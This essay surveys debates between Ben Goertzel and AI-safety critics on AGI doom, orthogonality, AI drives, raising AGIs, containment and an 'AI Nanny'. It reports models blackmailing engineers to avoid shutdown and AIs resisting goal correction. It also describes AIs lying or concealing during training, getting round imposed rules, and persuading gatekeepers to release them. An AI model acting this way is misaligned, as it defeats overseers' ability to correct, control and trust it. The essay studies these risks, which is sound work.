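# How AI Safety Writers Have Answered Ben Goertzel's Case Against AI Doom

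## What did Goertzel argue, and whom was he arguing with?

Ben Goertzel is a mathematician and AI researcher who has spent most of his working life trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. He expects AGI to lead to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and he accepts that in the worst case this could wipe out humanity. Since 2010, he has denied that this outcome is likely. Most of the people who answered him think it is likely, and many of them have some tie to Eliezer Yudkowsky, either through the research institute he co-founded or through LessWrong, the discussion site he started. Goertzel made most of his case in a blog post of October 2010 and an essay of October 2025.

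### Goertzel, Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute

When Goertzel argues about whether people should build AGI, he is arguing about his own work. He took his doctorate in 1989 and taught at universities in the United States, New Zealand and Australia before going into business. *Goertzel CV May 2021* (Goertzel, 2021) shows that he has since worked largely on attempts at AGI, alongside commercial products. Until 2001 he was chief technology officer of Webmind, a New York company where he managed more than 80 scientists and engineers. He then worked on Novamente, followed by OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and, from 2017, SingularityNET, a decentralised blockchain platform for AI services and AGI research. He also founded the AGI conference series.

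Yudkowsky set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's official purpose at first was to build a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" itself. Friendly AI was the institute's term for an AI whose goals are reliably good for humans. Yudkowsky thinks much of the difficulty lies in goal stability, meaning whether an AI that rewrites its own code keeps its original goals. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

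LessWrong began in February 2009. Yudkowsky seeded it with his earlier blog posts, and Cato Unbound's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes it as a community that tries to develop "the art of human rationality". The institute also recruited there, but anyone could comment, and commenters did not speak for the institute.

Goertzel and Yudkowsky have known each other since the late 1990s. In 2000, as Goertzel recalls in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Yudkowsky visited Webmind to persuade its staff to stop building AGI, or at least to think very hard about making it safe. He also showed Goertzel Flare, a programming language he was developing in order to build AGI. Goertzel thinks Yudkowsky has contradicted himself ever since, sometimes holding that only he can build AGI safely and sometimes that anyone who builds it will kill everybody. Yudkowsky may partly have just changed his mind. Timelines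 dates his realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to between 2000 and 2003, and the institute cancelled Flare in 2003.

Goertzel was the institute's Director of Research from 2007 to 2010, according to Timelines, though in 2025 he remembered being "Head of Research" in the "early aughts". LessWrong's wiki entry *Ben Goertzel* has him holding the title only in 2008, but Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) lists him as Director of Research at the institute's Singularity Summit in October 2009. The work-experience section of his CV omits the post.

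Goertzel's job was narrow, because he directed no research at the institute apart from OpenCog, which the institute and Novamente had jointly given seed funding in 2008. When the institute's leadership changed in 2009, its interest in OpenCog faded, and he eventually gave up the title. He stayed on as an adviser and was still one when he published his attack on the institute's central belief.

### The Scary Idea

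After Goertzel wrote a blog post about his AI project, OpenCog, readers influenced by the Singularity Institute commented repeatedly that building AGI without a proof of its safety was equivalent to killing everyone. Some said they hoped OpenCog would fail. One, probably not affiliated with the institute, compared going ahead to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel (2010) replied on 29 October 2010 with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which readers soon discussed in a LessWrong thread of the same title (2010).

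"Scary Idea" is Goertzel's name for the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end to the human race. His fuller wording limits the claim to people who press on towards AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous" AGI. An AI is provably Friendly if someone has shown by rigorous argument that it will be good for humans. Goertzel complained that people rarely clarified what "provably" meant. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under certain assumptions, so somebody has to judge whether those assumptions are reasonable. He asked whether that would be the great majority of scientists or the institute itself.

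Goertzel first conceded that AGI carries significant risks. He agreed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that it is a potential existential risk, meaning that in the worst case it could wipe out humanity, and he thought nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrower forms of AI could do so too. He also approved of most of what the institute did, including its conferences. But he disputed the claim that AGI was "highly likely" to wipe out humanity.

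Having found no clear written argument for that, he assembled one from four claims that he had often heard around the institute, without pinning them on any particular thinker:

1. A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans, and might well repurpose our molecules for its own ends. This is the random-mind argument.
2. Human values are complex and fragile. An AGI with roughly human values may not be good enough, because it is likely to drift quickly towards values with little or no place for ours.
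3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely: a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, as the system repeatedly improves itself. Humans would have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that starts from anything other than a provably Friendly design is highly likely to produce an AI that does not respect humans' right to exist.

Together, these premises imply that if someone builds advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design, it will probably undergo a hard takeoff. The resulting superintelligence would then probably not keep humans around, because the vast majority of possible minds would not. Goertzel agreed that this follows if one accepts the premises, and then examined them.

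He found the first "reasonably plausible" but was not convinced. He thought the relationship between breadth of intelligence and depth of empathy was a subtle question that nobody yet understood. He speculated that enough real-world intelligence might tend to bring a sense of connection with the universe that works against crushing other minds, but he was no more certain of this than of its opposite.

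He agreed much less with the other three. He did not think human values were fragile, because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms, and he expected them to keep changing alongside AGI. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but could not estimate the odds. He considered it very unlikely before some AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human. He expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual, which would give people time to study what they were building. He had no strong sense of the odds for a takeoff from an AGI that seemed friendly but had not been proved so. Those odds would depend on features of the system that researchers had not yet identified.

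Even such modest doubts weaken the conclusion, because the chance of disaster along this route is the chance of a hard takeoff multiplied by the chance that the takeoff ends badly. If each were 70% (an illustration, not Goertzel's figures), the product would be 49%, which is terrifying but hardly "highly likely". Defending the conclusion therefore requires confidence in both steps, and Goertzel could find no careful argument for either. He wrote that showing that something scary is possible is very different from showing that it is likely. He worried a lot more about nasty people using early AGIs for mass destruction than about this route to disaster.

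### Proof, experiment and the cost of waiting

If the Scary Idea is right, the sensible course is to stop practical work on AGI until someone has a provably Friendly design. Goertzel doubted that such a design was feasible. Because real computers obey physics, a proof would have to rest on today's physics, and it might become irrelevant when that physics is revised. He also thought "Friendliness" was nebulous. Humans grasp their own values mostly through practice and empathy, so even a proof that a system will always pursue a goal G would be of little use if nobody can write down the right G. Goertzel dismissed Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for getting human values into an AI, as great science fiction and "incredibly infeasible".

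His last objection came from his own design work. He had sketched a system called GOLEM, which he regarded as a possible path to provable safety and closer to it than anything the institute had made public. But GOLEM would need an impractical amount of computing power. He suspected that the problem was general, and that any highly intelligent system running on realistic resources must be somewhat unpredictable. If he was right, requiring proof of safety before building AGI would mean never building it.

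Goertzel wanted researchers to experiment instead. They would build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, laboratory helpers, video game characters and robot maids, and study their ethics as well as their cognition. They would use the results to work towards a theory of how intelligence and ethics develop in such systems. Humanity would then choose its next step with far better knowledge than it had in 2010. It might go on to build superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny", a system that watches over the human race and keeps dangerous technologies from going awry. He recognized that a believer in the Scary Idea would reject the whole plan because one of the toddlers might rapidly become far more intelligent.

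Goertzel also argued that delay would do harm, because many people die every day and advanced AGI could help to cure diseases, extend lives and guard against other dangerous technologies. Reversing the Holocaust comparison, he half-jokingly told those who would hold back beneficial AGI over speculative fears that "you're killing my grandma". His serious point was that if people die because of delay, a merely possible catastrophe is not enough to justify an open-ended delay. He added that nobody was going to stop technological progress voluntarily, so the practical question was whether people would develop AGI responsibly.

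### The 2025 essay

Fifteen years later the institute had a much larger audience. MIRI had prioritized broad public communication over technical research, as it explained in *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* (2023). In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by then MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Like the fuller form of the Scary Idea, their claim is conditional. It concerns a superintelligence built with anything remotely like current technologies. Goertzel replied on 1 October 2025 in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*. He still granted that nobody can rule out extinction, and still objected to the leap from "can't rule it out" to "almost certainly". He said his conclusion was largely the same as in his 2010 post, but the reasons he gave had changed more than he acknowledged.

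In 2010 Goertzel had wondered whether the random-mind argument was true. Now he said it probably was, but that it didn't matter, because choosing a mind at random would be bizarre and difficult and nobody is going to do it. People will instead build what he calls "mind children", systems that start out with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. This is a strong point. Friendly minds could be rare among all possible minds and still be common among the minds that a particular process produces. For example, almost no random string of letters is an English sentence, but people trying to write English produce sentences nearly every time.

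He had also grown surer that intelligence and values go together. He was arguing against the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any goal. Goertzel accepts the thesis in theory but argues that in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values. He argues that mammals are more generally intelligent than reptiles and tend to show more compassion, and that humans extend compassion more widely than most other mammals because their greater intelligence lets them empathise with creatures unlike themselves. He also sees a hint that AI can learn values in large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, because developers can meaningfully influence their behaviour through training. This is a separate point, since a mind might be easy to teach without becoming kinder as it grew smarter. By May 2026,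 when he debated Liron Shapira on the podcast *Doom Debates!*, his language had hardened. He called the thesis "dishonest", and Shapira (2026) used the word to head a section of the recording, *Dr Ben Goertzel vs Liron Shapira*.

The underlying disagreement is about what intelligence is. Goertzel thinks Yudkowsky treats it as pure mathematical optimisation, cut off from the experience, body and social life that shape actual minds. He sees an intelligent system as self-organising, seeking both to survive and to outgrow itself, and developing together with its surroundings. He therefore expects a system that can improve itself to superintelligence to tend towards nuance and adaptability. The doom scenario, he argues, needs a mind that understands the universe extraordinarily broadly yet pursues one narrow goal pig-headedly. He calls that combination possible in theory but sees no reason to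 expect it.

If upbringing and surroundings shape an AI's values, who raises it matters a great deal. Goertzel says people can control the system's architecture, who owns it, and the applications from which it first learns. His current project is Hyperon, an AGI system that he wants to be capable of self-understanding, reflection and moral agency. He had already recommended openness in 2010, but by 2025 he was making a separate safety argument for it. He thinks thousands or millions of contributors with different interests are far less likely than a single company or army to give an AGI one narrow and destructive goal. Open-source software, he says, is often safer than closed software for similar reasons. He acknowledges that none of this guarantees a good outcome.

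He had also broadened his old worry about nasty people with early AGIs to cover the whole period between early AGI and superintelligence. He expected human-level AGI around 2029, though not from scaled-up language models alone. He worried that if automation destroyed jobs faster than new ones appeared, countries too poor to pay their citizens a basic income could face mass displacement, followed by terrorism and fascist crackdowns. An AGI that developed in such a world might learn the wrong lessons from it.

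In 2010, Goertzel thought the main harm of the Scary Idea was the good that people would forgo if they believed it. In his 2025 essay, he argued that fear makes the catastrophe itself more likely. Alarm could drive AGI development underground, into the hands of the least scrupulous developers, or it could produce rules that hand control to a small elite. Either way, careful people would leave the field to those who care nothing for safety. The idea's larger audience made this more pressing. In 2010 he had been glad that only a small subset of futurists held the Scary Idea, but by 2025 he hesitated to answer the book in case he drew more attention to it.

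## Would an AI raised by people go on caring about them?

Goertzel's optimism depends on people being able to build an AI that starts out caring about them, and on that AI continuing to care once it is far more intelligent than they are. His critics have doubted both since 2010. By 2026 he was openly describing the limits of his own arguments.

### Intelligence and empathy

In 2010 Goertzel speculated that intelligence might bring empathy with it, and several people in the LessWrong thread on his post objected. One thought it obvious that a mind could have any combination of intelligence and empathy. Another pointed out that the two may go together in animals because evolution produced both, rather than because one produced the other, and that AI researchers were not using natural selection to build their machines. A third suggested that evolution might have linked the two because social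 animals need empathy almost as much as eyesight, while solitary animals never develop language and so never become very intelligent. If that is right, animals should feel empathy mainly for the creatures their ancestors lived among, and there is no reason to expect any in a mind that engineers design.

This also weakens Goertzel's 2025 comparison between mammals and reptiles. Mammals rear their young and most reptiles do not, so compassion would have been useful to mammals regardless of how intelligent they were.

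In a comment that another reader quoted with approval, FrankAdamek doubted that upbringing would be enough to make an AI care about people, because what you can teach a mind depends on the kind of mind it is. Parents spent centuries teaching their children that sex before marriage is wrong, and many of those children broke the rule even though humans have a built-in desire for social acceptance. Tigers lack that desire, and a hungry tiger may bite off its handler's arm no matter how long the handler has cared for it. Adamek agreed that nobody plans to build an AI with no concern for human life, but thought many people assume that giving it such concern is easy. The tiger comparison shows that a teacher's kindness is not enough, but it doesn't show that raising an AI is hopeless, because engineers can choose an AI's motives in a way that handlers cannot choose a tiger's.

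### Would a wise AI prefer to cooperate?

One commenter who sided with Goertzel went further than he had, arguing that a mind cannot pass a certain level of intelligence without empathy. The commenter reasoned that an AI that destroyed humanity for a quick gain would lose the benefits of cooperating with people over a potentially endless future, and that pursuing its own interests so badly would be a failure of intelligence.

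Someone offered human psychopaths as a counterexample, since they lack empathy and many seem to do all right. The commenter replied that psychopaths aren't intelligent enough, and don't live long enough, for the lost opportunities to end up hurting them. But another participant observed that society makes no effort to root out psychopaths who understand that cooperation benefits them. Such people cooperate without empathy, and would presumably stop if cooperating no longer benefited them.

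A critic then asked how much empathy the commenter felt for an *E. coli* bacterium. The commenter said none, because nobody can play positive-sum games (exchanges that leave both sides better off) with a bacterium. This concedes a lot, because it implies that an AI would care about us only if we had something to offer it. The critic doubted that we would, because a godlike AI that wanted humans could make some, or could replace them with something more efficient that didn't complain or rebel.

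The economic law of comparative advantage seems to offer a way out, since two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI can make either 100 chips or 100 meals in an hour, and a human can make either 1 chip or 5 meals. The AI gives up one chip for every meal it makes, while the human gives up only a fifth of a chip. If the AI has a use for meals, it can trade 3 chips for 5 of the human's meals. It would have given up 5 chips to make them itself, so it gains 2 chips for each hour the human works. The human also gains 2 chips, because an hour spent making chips would have produced only one.

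This compares trading with the human to ignoring the human. Other commenters credited a participant called Nesov with noticing that a superintelligence could also turn its trading partner into something else. Suppose the energy and materials that sustain the human could instead run a machine that makes 10 chips an hour. The AI would then gain 10 chips an hour by converting the human's resources and only 2 by trading. Even if the conversion used up 800 chips, the extra 8 an hour would make up for them in 100 hours. Even without conversion, trade might not benefit the AI. It can make 2 chips in 72 seconds, so it loses by trading if dealing with a slow-thinking human takes up more than 72 seconds of each hour.

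The reply assumes that conversion would be easy, and people would presumably do their best to make it difficult. Even so, it shows that comparative advantage does not guarantee safety. Goertzel's defender also suggested that an AI might commit itself to benevolence so that any more powerful being would be benevolent to it, but then our survival would depend on its guesses about beings that may not exist. These objections do not apply to an AI that values humans for their own sake. People who love their grandmother do not weigh her company against the rent they could get for her flat. The question is whether a superintelligence would have such values and keep them.

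### Mickey Mouse and the basic AI drives

Goertzel discussed that question with Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, in a written dialogue from January to May 2012. In his technical work, Goertzel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. A machine that reshaped every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse could be extremely intelligent by that definition, but Goertzel felt that its goal was stupid and somehow out of harmony with the cosmos.

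Muehlhauser answered that making Mickey Mouse shapes was a stupid goal only by the standard of Goertzel's own goals. He proposed dropping the word "stupid" and asking whether a machine that had this goal, and was vastly better than humans at achieving goals, would ever decide to change it. He thought it unlikely because of the basic AI drives, Steve Omohundro's claim that most goals lead an AI to protect itself, keep its goals, improve itself and gather resources. These drives do not require anything like a survival instinct. An AI that wants Mickey Mouse shapes will end up with fewer of them if somebody switches it off, if it runs short of molecules, or if it comes to want something else. It judges any new goal by the one it already has, and so rejects the change.

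Goertzel suspected that such a machine was impossible. Pursuing an explicit goal takes a lot of computation, so he expected any real mind to run partly on unconscious processes that interact with the world around it. Its goals might then drift, and he had a strong intuition that they would drift away from Mickey Mouse. He admitted he had no rigorous argument for this, but said the institute had none for the opposite view either.

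If drift through experience can make a superintelligence stop wanting to make Mickey Mouse shapes, it might also make it stop wanting to look after humans. Goertzel therefore needs drift to favour some goals over others, and in 2012 he could offer only a rough account of why it would. He called a goal stupid if a highly intelligent system that was free to revise its goals while interacting with the universe would be very unlikely to end up with it. This definition doesn't establish which goals are stupid.

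Goertzel also thought that Omohundro's argument depended on evolution. It would hold if many separate AIs competed for resources, but it might fail for a "mindplex", a network of minds more unified than a human society and less unified than a single person. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) then discusses a similar argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that doesn't mention competition. Bostrom claimed that certain intermediate aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents were therefore likely to pursue them. Goertzel accepted the first claim but thought the second followed only if something like natural selection had produced the agents.

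Muehlhauser replied that an intelligent system makes plans, and so tends to pursue whatever helps it reach its goal. He added that if engineers tried to forbid this with fixed rules, a superhuman AGI would see that it could do better by getting round them. He seems to be right. A chess program protects its queen because losing it makes winning less likely, even though the program did not evolve. Goertzel's objection also counts against his own later views, because if engineering frees AIs from evolved drives, it may also deprive them of the compassion that evolution gave mammals.

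Goertzel was more convincing when he objected that "a wide range" of goals is much less than nearly all feasible goals. Bostrom's claim does not show that the particular AIs people build will try to protect themselves and gather resources. But people are likely to choose goals that extra resources would help with, such as running a business or curing a disease. An AI that cared about humans would also have reasons to protect itself and gather resources, which might not be bad, so the danger depends largely on the AI's final goal.

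Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Goertzel asked who cared what was possible "in principle" and proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that intelligence and final goals are "highly and subtly interdependent" in practice. Bostrom had written that a superintelligence that valued only calculating the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. Goertzel objected that Bostrom gave no evidence for this. He argued that calculating pi doesn't require superintelligence, so a superintelligence with that goal would very likely end up pursuing something less idiotic once it was connected to the real world.

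A commenter called pi a horrible example, because people happily devote their lives to proving theorems about its digits, inventing faster algorithms and building supercomputers to run them. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks pi could not occupy a clever mind. But unlike any mathematician, Bostrom's machine values nothing except pi.

Readers of Muehlhauser and Goertzel also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. One thought the institute's supporters had made a mistake by defending an "orthogonality thesis" at all, since the burden was on those who thought that great intelligence reveals something about a system's goals. Another argued that it does, because evolution tends to produce large cooperative systems and arbitrary goals tend not to evolve. The weakness of this argument, like that of the argument from animal empathy, is that it concerns minds that evolve.

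Goertzel ended the dialogue by saying that intuition was far stronger than reason on both sides. His own intuition was that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if raised properly, though he could fully justify only the claim that it might.

### Bringing up baby AGI

What would raising it properly involve, and how would anyone know that it had worked? A LessWrong poster whom Goertzel addressed as Stuart pressed this point during the 2012 meeting of the AGI conference series. In *The challenges of bringing up AIs*, he argued that people who want to raise an AI like a child are projecting a child's mind onto it. If the AI behaves well, they will conclude that it has become good. But good behaviour is consistent with four different outcomes:

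- The AI has become friendly.
- It has learned to lie and conceal.
- It will behave completely differently once it leaves the setting in which people trained and tested it.
- It has formed the wrong concepts, for example of "human" or "suffering", because its teachers never thought to explain what seemed obvious to them.

Goertzel denied that he was naively treating OpenCog as a child. He said his confidence came from understanding how OpenCog worked, including the many ways it differed from a human mind, and he wanted critics to argue about specific designs. Stuart responded by asking which parts of OpenCog would distinguish the four outcomes. He also asked Goertzel to describe how the system would learn to love people without using the word "love" or a synonym. Anyone who can't do that, he said, is hoping that the AI will happen to arrive at the same unspoken understanding of love that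 humans share.

Goertzel said his team was too busy building OpenCog to work out a full answer, but he sketched one. OpenCog stores its goals explicitly, along with its estimates of how likely each action is to serve them in a given context. Researchers could inspect these records in a young system doing simple things and check that it was friendly. As it matured, they could watch for any trend towards the other three outcomes. He conceded that the records of a complex OpenCog might be hard to understand.

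This is a more serious proposal than judging an AI by its manners, and one commenter explained in a long reply how much it could achieve. The commenter thought that readable source code would make it fairly easy to detect lying in a young AI, if its builders cared enough to look. It would be much harder to rule out mistaken concepts or changes in behaviour in new settings, because reading the current code does not show what it will do in very different circumstances. A program that learns to recognise tanks from photographs where every tank is under a cloudy sky will do well on those photographs and fail elsewhere. Similarly, researchers might satisfy themselves that an AI knows what a sentient being is without ever testing it on someone in cryonic storage. If an upbringing left these problems unsolved, it would appear to succeed while the AI was young, but the AI would kill its makers once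 it was smarter than they were. Even so, the commenter thought there was a more than even chance that a friendly AI would need a slow stage of teaching similar to babyhood.

Others returned to the point about the tiger. One wrote that psychopaths share almost all of their brain's design with everyone else, yet nobody can reliably teach them our values. Another said that children respond to child-rearing because of specific adaptations in the human mind, which scientists have not finished identifying. On this view, anyone who expects an AI to respond the same way must either deny this or have somehow reproduced the adaptations in code. Goertzel asked what properties a mind needs for a good upbringing to work on it, and nobody gave him a precise list. Without one, neither he nor his critics could show whether OpenCog had the necessary properties.

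### What Goertzel told Shapira

By 2026 Goertzel was willing to say more exactly what he accepted. Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, separated three claims that people run together when they argue about orthogonality:

- At least one possible AI combines extreme intelligence with repugnant values. Goertzel thought this was probably true.
- Such AIs make up a large share of all possible AIs. He was less sure about this.
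- People will actually build one. He said this was the version to care about, and Shapira agreed.

When Goertzel called the thesis dishonest, he meant that it draws attention away from what people are likely to build and toward what could exist. He said that a random child might not love him, but that his own children were not random because he had raised them.

Shapira expected AIs to get rapidly better at steering the world towards whatever they want. He worried that this would lead to conflict, since everyone lives on "the same game board" and one agent's success can mean another's failure. Goertzel called this a childish way to look at the universe. He accepted that a superintelligence would be extremely good at achieving goals but doubted that this would be what mattered to it. He said he could beat his five-year-old daughter at every game in the playground, but that this hardly sums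 up his life. His daughter is safe with him because he loves her, so the example assumes what Shapira was questioning, that a superintelligence would care about people.

When Shapira asked about a lab that pushed AI past human level without giving it any particular values, Goertzel said he would much rather put compassion into the system explicitly. Shapira said that this was a good statement of the alignment problem, and that it seemed hard. Goertzel compared it to bringing up children, which he thought was "not that hard", and said his three adult children had turned out to be pretty nice people.

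Shapira replied that it was difficult to tell how much of people's compassion was built in. Goertzel granted that the capacity for it was, and said that a loving upbringing brings it out. He thought an AI would need both too. Engineers would first have to design a system that has motives at its core and tries to understand itself and others, with compassion as one of its top-level goals. They would then have to raise it by working with it on beneficial projects. He thought this would be no harder than other major feats of engineering.

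Goertzel largely agrees here with what Adamek had said about the tiger. His optimism also depends on these things being done, and he told Shapira that the mainstream AI industry was not doing them. He considered today's agents a shallow wrapper around a program that predicts the next word.

Goertzel had tried to work out mathematically how an AGI's values would change as it rewrote itself. He had a reasonably rigorous argument that an AGI that is already compassionate and has the right architecture is likely to stay compassionate. He had also looked for an argument that a nasty AGI would become compassionate, but had not found one that convinced even him, though he still thought it might be true.

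He also could not prove that an AGI near human level would keep its goals. His argument for goal stability works only above a certain level of intelligence, where a system can come close to simulating the consequences of a change to its code before making it. An AGI barely as intelligent as a human cannot do this nearly as well, but it can take precautions, such as testing each change on a copy of itself. Goertzel's team had adopted that precaution with OmegaClaw, an experimental agent that rewrites its own code and had sometimes left itself unable to function.

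These admissions leave a gap in Goertzel's case. An AGI could start out compassionate, lose its compassion while revising itself near human level, and then become intelligent enough to preserve its remaining values. Goertzel has no argument that it would recover. He expects an AGI to significantly surpass human level within about a year of reaching it, so there might be little time to notice the change. Shapira raised much the same worry, that the early versions might settle on something horrible for humans. Goertzel answered that the main obstacle to a proof was the lack of a workable formal model of the human world, and that hardly anyone was trying to build one.

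### Evidence from trained models

Researchers can now test whether values that people train into an AI carry over to new situations, at least in language models. In earlier research, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, placed models from several companies in fictional ethical dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, reports that training older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut misbehaviour on one such test to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut misbehaviour by more than a factor of three, although this material had nothing to do with the test scenario. Training on cases that closely resembled the test raised scores on that test but did not improve the results of separate audits.

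Kutasov and colleagues' successes give some support to Goertzel's belief that teaching can instil values that carry over to new situations, though the researchers were not replying to him. The training that improved only the test score has the same weakness as the tank detector. Both results come from models that people can still test and retrain.

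## Is it safer to build AGI step by step and in the open?

Goertzel wants to learn what makes an AGI safe by building simple ones first. He would publish the code and go ahead without a proof of safety. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) defend this as a middle course in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. They doubt that any method will guarantee that an advanced AGI is friendly, but they deny that people must therefore either hold AGI back or develop it recklessly. Critics worry that the experiments could be fatal, and that open code would reach people who take less care.

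### Testing a program that might take over

Several people in the 2010 LessWrong thread argued from their experience of writing software. One wrote that programs nearly always have bugs in whatever their makers haven't tested, because people are bad at predicting what complex programs will do. An untested AGI would therefore probably have bugs in the "not killing us all" parts. Programmers normally find and fix bugs by running the program, but if it might rapidly improve itself beyond anyone's control, running it is dangerous even in a test environment. Its builders could test the components separately, but one commenter said they would never trust a program that had passed only those tests.

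A sceptic asked why the machine couldn't fix its own bugs, as some programming tools already do. The answer was that an AI with a bug in its goals won't want to fix it. Suppose engineers want an AI to cure patients but mistakenly give it the goal of emptying hospital beds. However good it was at finding other faults in its code, it would refuse to correct this goal for the same reason that the Mickey Mouse machine would keep its own.

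The sceptic's argument about containment was better. The sceptic thought it was a fallacy to assume that people could build an intelligent machine but not a test harness to restrain it. The sceptic expected people to cite the AI-box experiment, which purports to show that a confined AI could talk its human gatekeeper into releasing it, but answered that nobody would give one person the key and let the machine chat with them.

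Goertzel expected gradual progress to give researchers time to learn. Another commenter answered that physicists took years to reach nuclear fission, but the reaction itself takes almost no time, and that understanding the bomb better would not have saved anyone in Hiroshima. The comparison partly supports Goertzel's view, since physicists learned a great deal from piles of uranium too small to sustain a chain reaction. But they could calculate how close each pile was to sustaining one, and nobody can calculate how close an AI is to a hard takeoff.

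By 2026 Goertzel's team had built an experiment of the kind he had recommended, a self-modifying agent called OmegaClaw that combines a language model with a symbolic memory of what it has done and why. He told Shapira that the agent tries to do what its user wants but sometimes misunderstands completely and "will go off and do the wrong dumb thing". His team then has to rein it in and restart it. He thought it wasn't smart enough to be dangerous, except by helping people do dumb things. It did not yet have the compassionate goal system he planned to add by the end of the summer, so these failures don't show whether that system works.

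OmegaClaw gives some support to learning by building. The agent disabled itself, the team noticed, and the agent now tests changes on a clone first. But a clone whose goals had shifted slightly might work perfectly well, which would make the fault harder to spot than a breakdown. The 2010 argument about bugs concerns this kind of fault. The project also shows why containment may be harder than the sceptic thought. Goertzel found that a comparable agent shut in a box with limited data was "just not as interesting", because much of OmegaClaw's ability comes from looking things up on the internet. Developers who want a capable system will be tempted to connect it to the internet.

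Goertzel had hoped not to rely on experiments, but he could prove little about systems small enough to build now. He concluded that researchers would need a mixture of theory and practice.

### How much rigour is too much?

Part of the 2010 argument was about what Yudkowsky's side meant by a proof. One commenter thought Goertzel had overstated what that side was demanding. On this reading, the AI should prove to itself, before it changes its own code, that the change will preserve its values. The designers need only understand human values and their own system well enough before they build it. The commenter compared two ways of fixing bad code. A programmer can patch whatever seems related to the bug until the symptom disappears, or can first work out how the whole program operates. The second takes longer but is less likely to create a new bug elsewhere.

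Even that takes time, and a rival may not wait. One commenter described the relation between risk and rigour as U-shaped, because a project with too little rigour ends in disaster and one with too much loses to a less rigorous project. Another doubted that a complete proof was feasible, since nobody had managed one for anything nearly so complex and the proof would be as likely to contain mistakes as the program. This commenter still wanted researchers to work towards one, and complained that they were publishing everything and taking no precautions.

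Someone else used numbers to argue that Goertzel could not dismiss the Scary Idea merely because it was unlikely. They assigned a value of 0 to stopping to work on safety, 1 to successful AGI, and −1,000,000 to the end of humanity. If going ahead carries a 1% chance of extinction, its expected value is about −9,999. If there is only a 1% chance that this estimate of the danger is right, and otherwise all goes well, the expected value is still about −99, so stopping looks better in both cases.

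The weak point in this calculation is that stopping is worth 0 only if everyone else stops too. Suppose, using my own illustrative figures, that a rival will go ahead regardless, with a 2% chance of extinction. If the careful team steps aside, the expected value is about −19,999, which is twice as bad as letting that team build AGI first with a 1% risk. A commenter made the same point without figures, saying that caution makes your AGI more likely to be friendly but less likely to be the one that matters. This commenter concluded that more people should work on Friendly AI, not that fewer should work on AGI. That conclusion follows only if warnings fail to slow the rivals down. A supporter of the institute replied that much of its work was spreading the warning, so that other teams would take more care too.

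One participant proposed a compromise under the slogan "Open loop until we have a proof". A team would build AGIs about as clever as the cleverest humans, but would not let them run improved versions of themselves. The AGIs would design a Friendly AI and write the proof, and humans would check it. The proposer thought this team could stay about a year ahead of reckless rivals, but that a team that waited for a proof before building any AGI probably could not. Others asked how anyone would cap the machines' intelligence, or stop one from using a security hole to rewrite itself. The plan also requires humans to state correctly what the proof should prove, and Goertzel had already doubted that they could.

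The economist Robin Hanson agreed with Goertzel in rejecting the institute's remedy, but his outlook was much bleaker. In *Goertzel on Friendly AI* (2010), which a commenter quoted in the thread, he was sceptical that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. Even if it could, he thought there was only a remote chance that a provably friendly design would restrain it, and an even smaller chance that the design would come from a small, secretive team. But he expected machine intelligence to speed up economic growth suddenly, and competition to produce creatures whose values we would dislike. In that sense he considered "a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI" likely. He saw little point in trying to prevent it any time soon, since he thought an attempt at world government would be riskier.

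### The AI Nanny

Goertzel had his own idea for delaying the Singularity, the runaway technological change that superintelligence would bring. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) describes an AI with mildly superhuman intelligence and powers of surveillance that would either prevent the Singularity for good or delay it until people understood how to bring it about safely. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he had wondered whether such a machine might be the best way to reach a Singularity "according to our values".

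The Nanny would connect to a worldwide surveillance network and control humanity's robots. According to *Nanny AI*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, it would also reinterpret its goals when humans prompted it to, block any technology that would hinder it, and hand over control to another AI at a set time. Goertzel acknowledged the risk but thought it might be a necessary evil.

Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, his colleague at the institute, objected that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. In particular, they thought its goals would probably have to survive radical self-modification. Goertzel complained in his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser that they had asserted this without explaining why. He thought one could build a Nanny significantly smarter than humans without designing it to radically rewrite itself.

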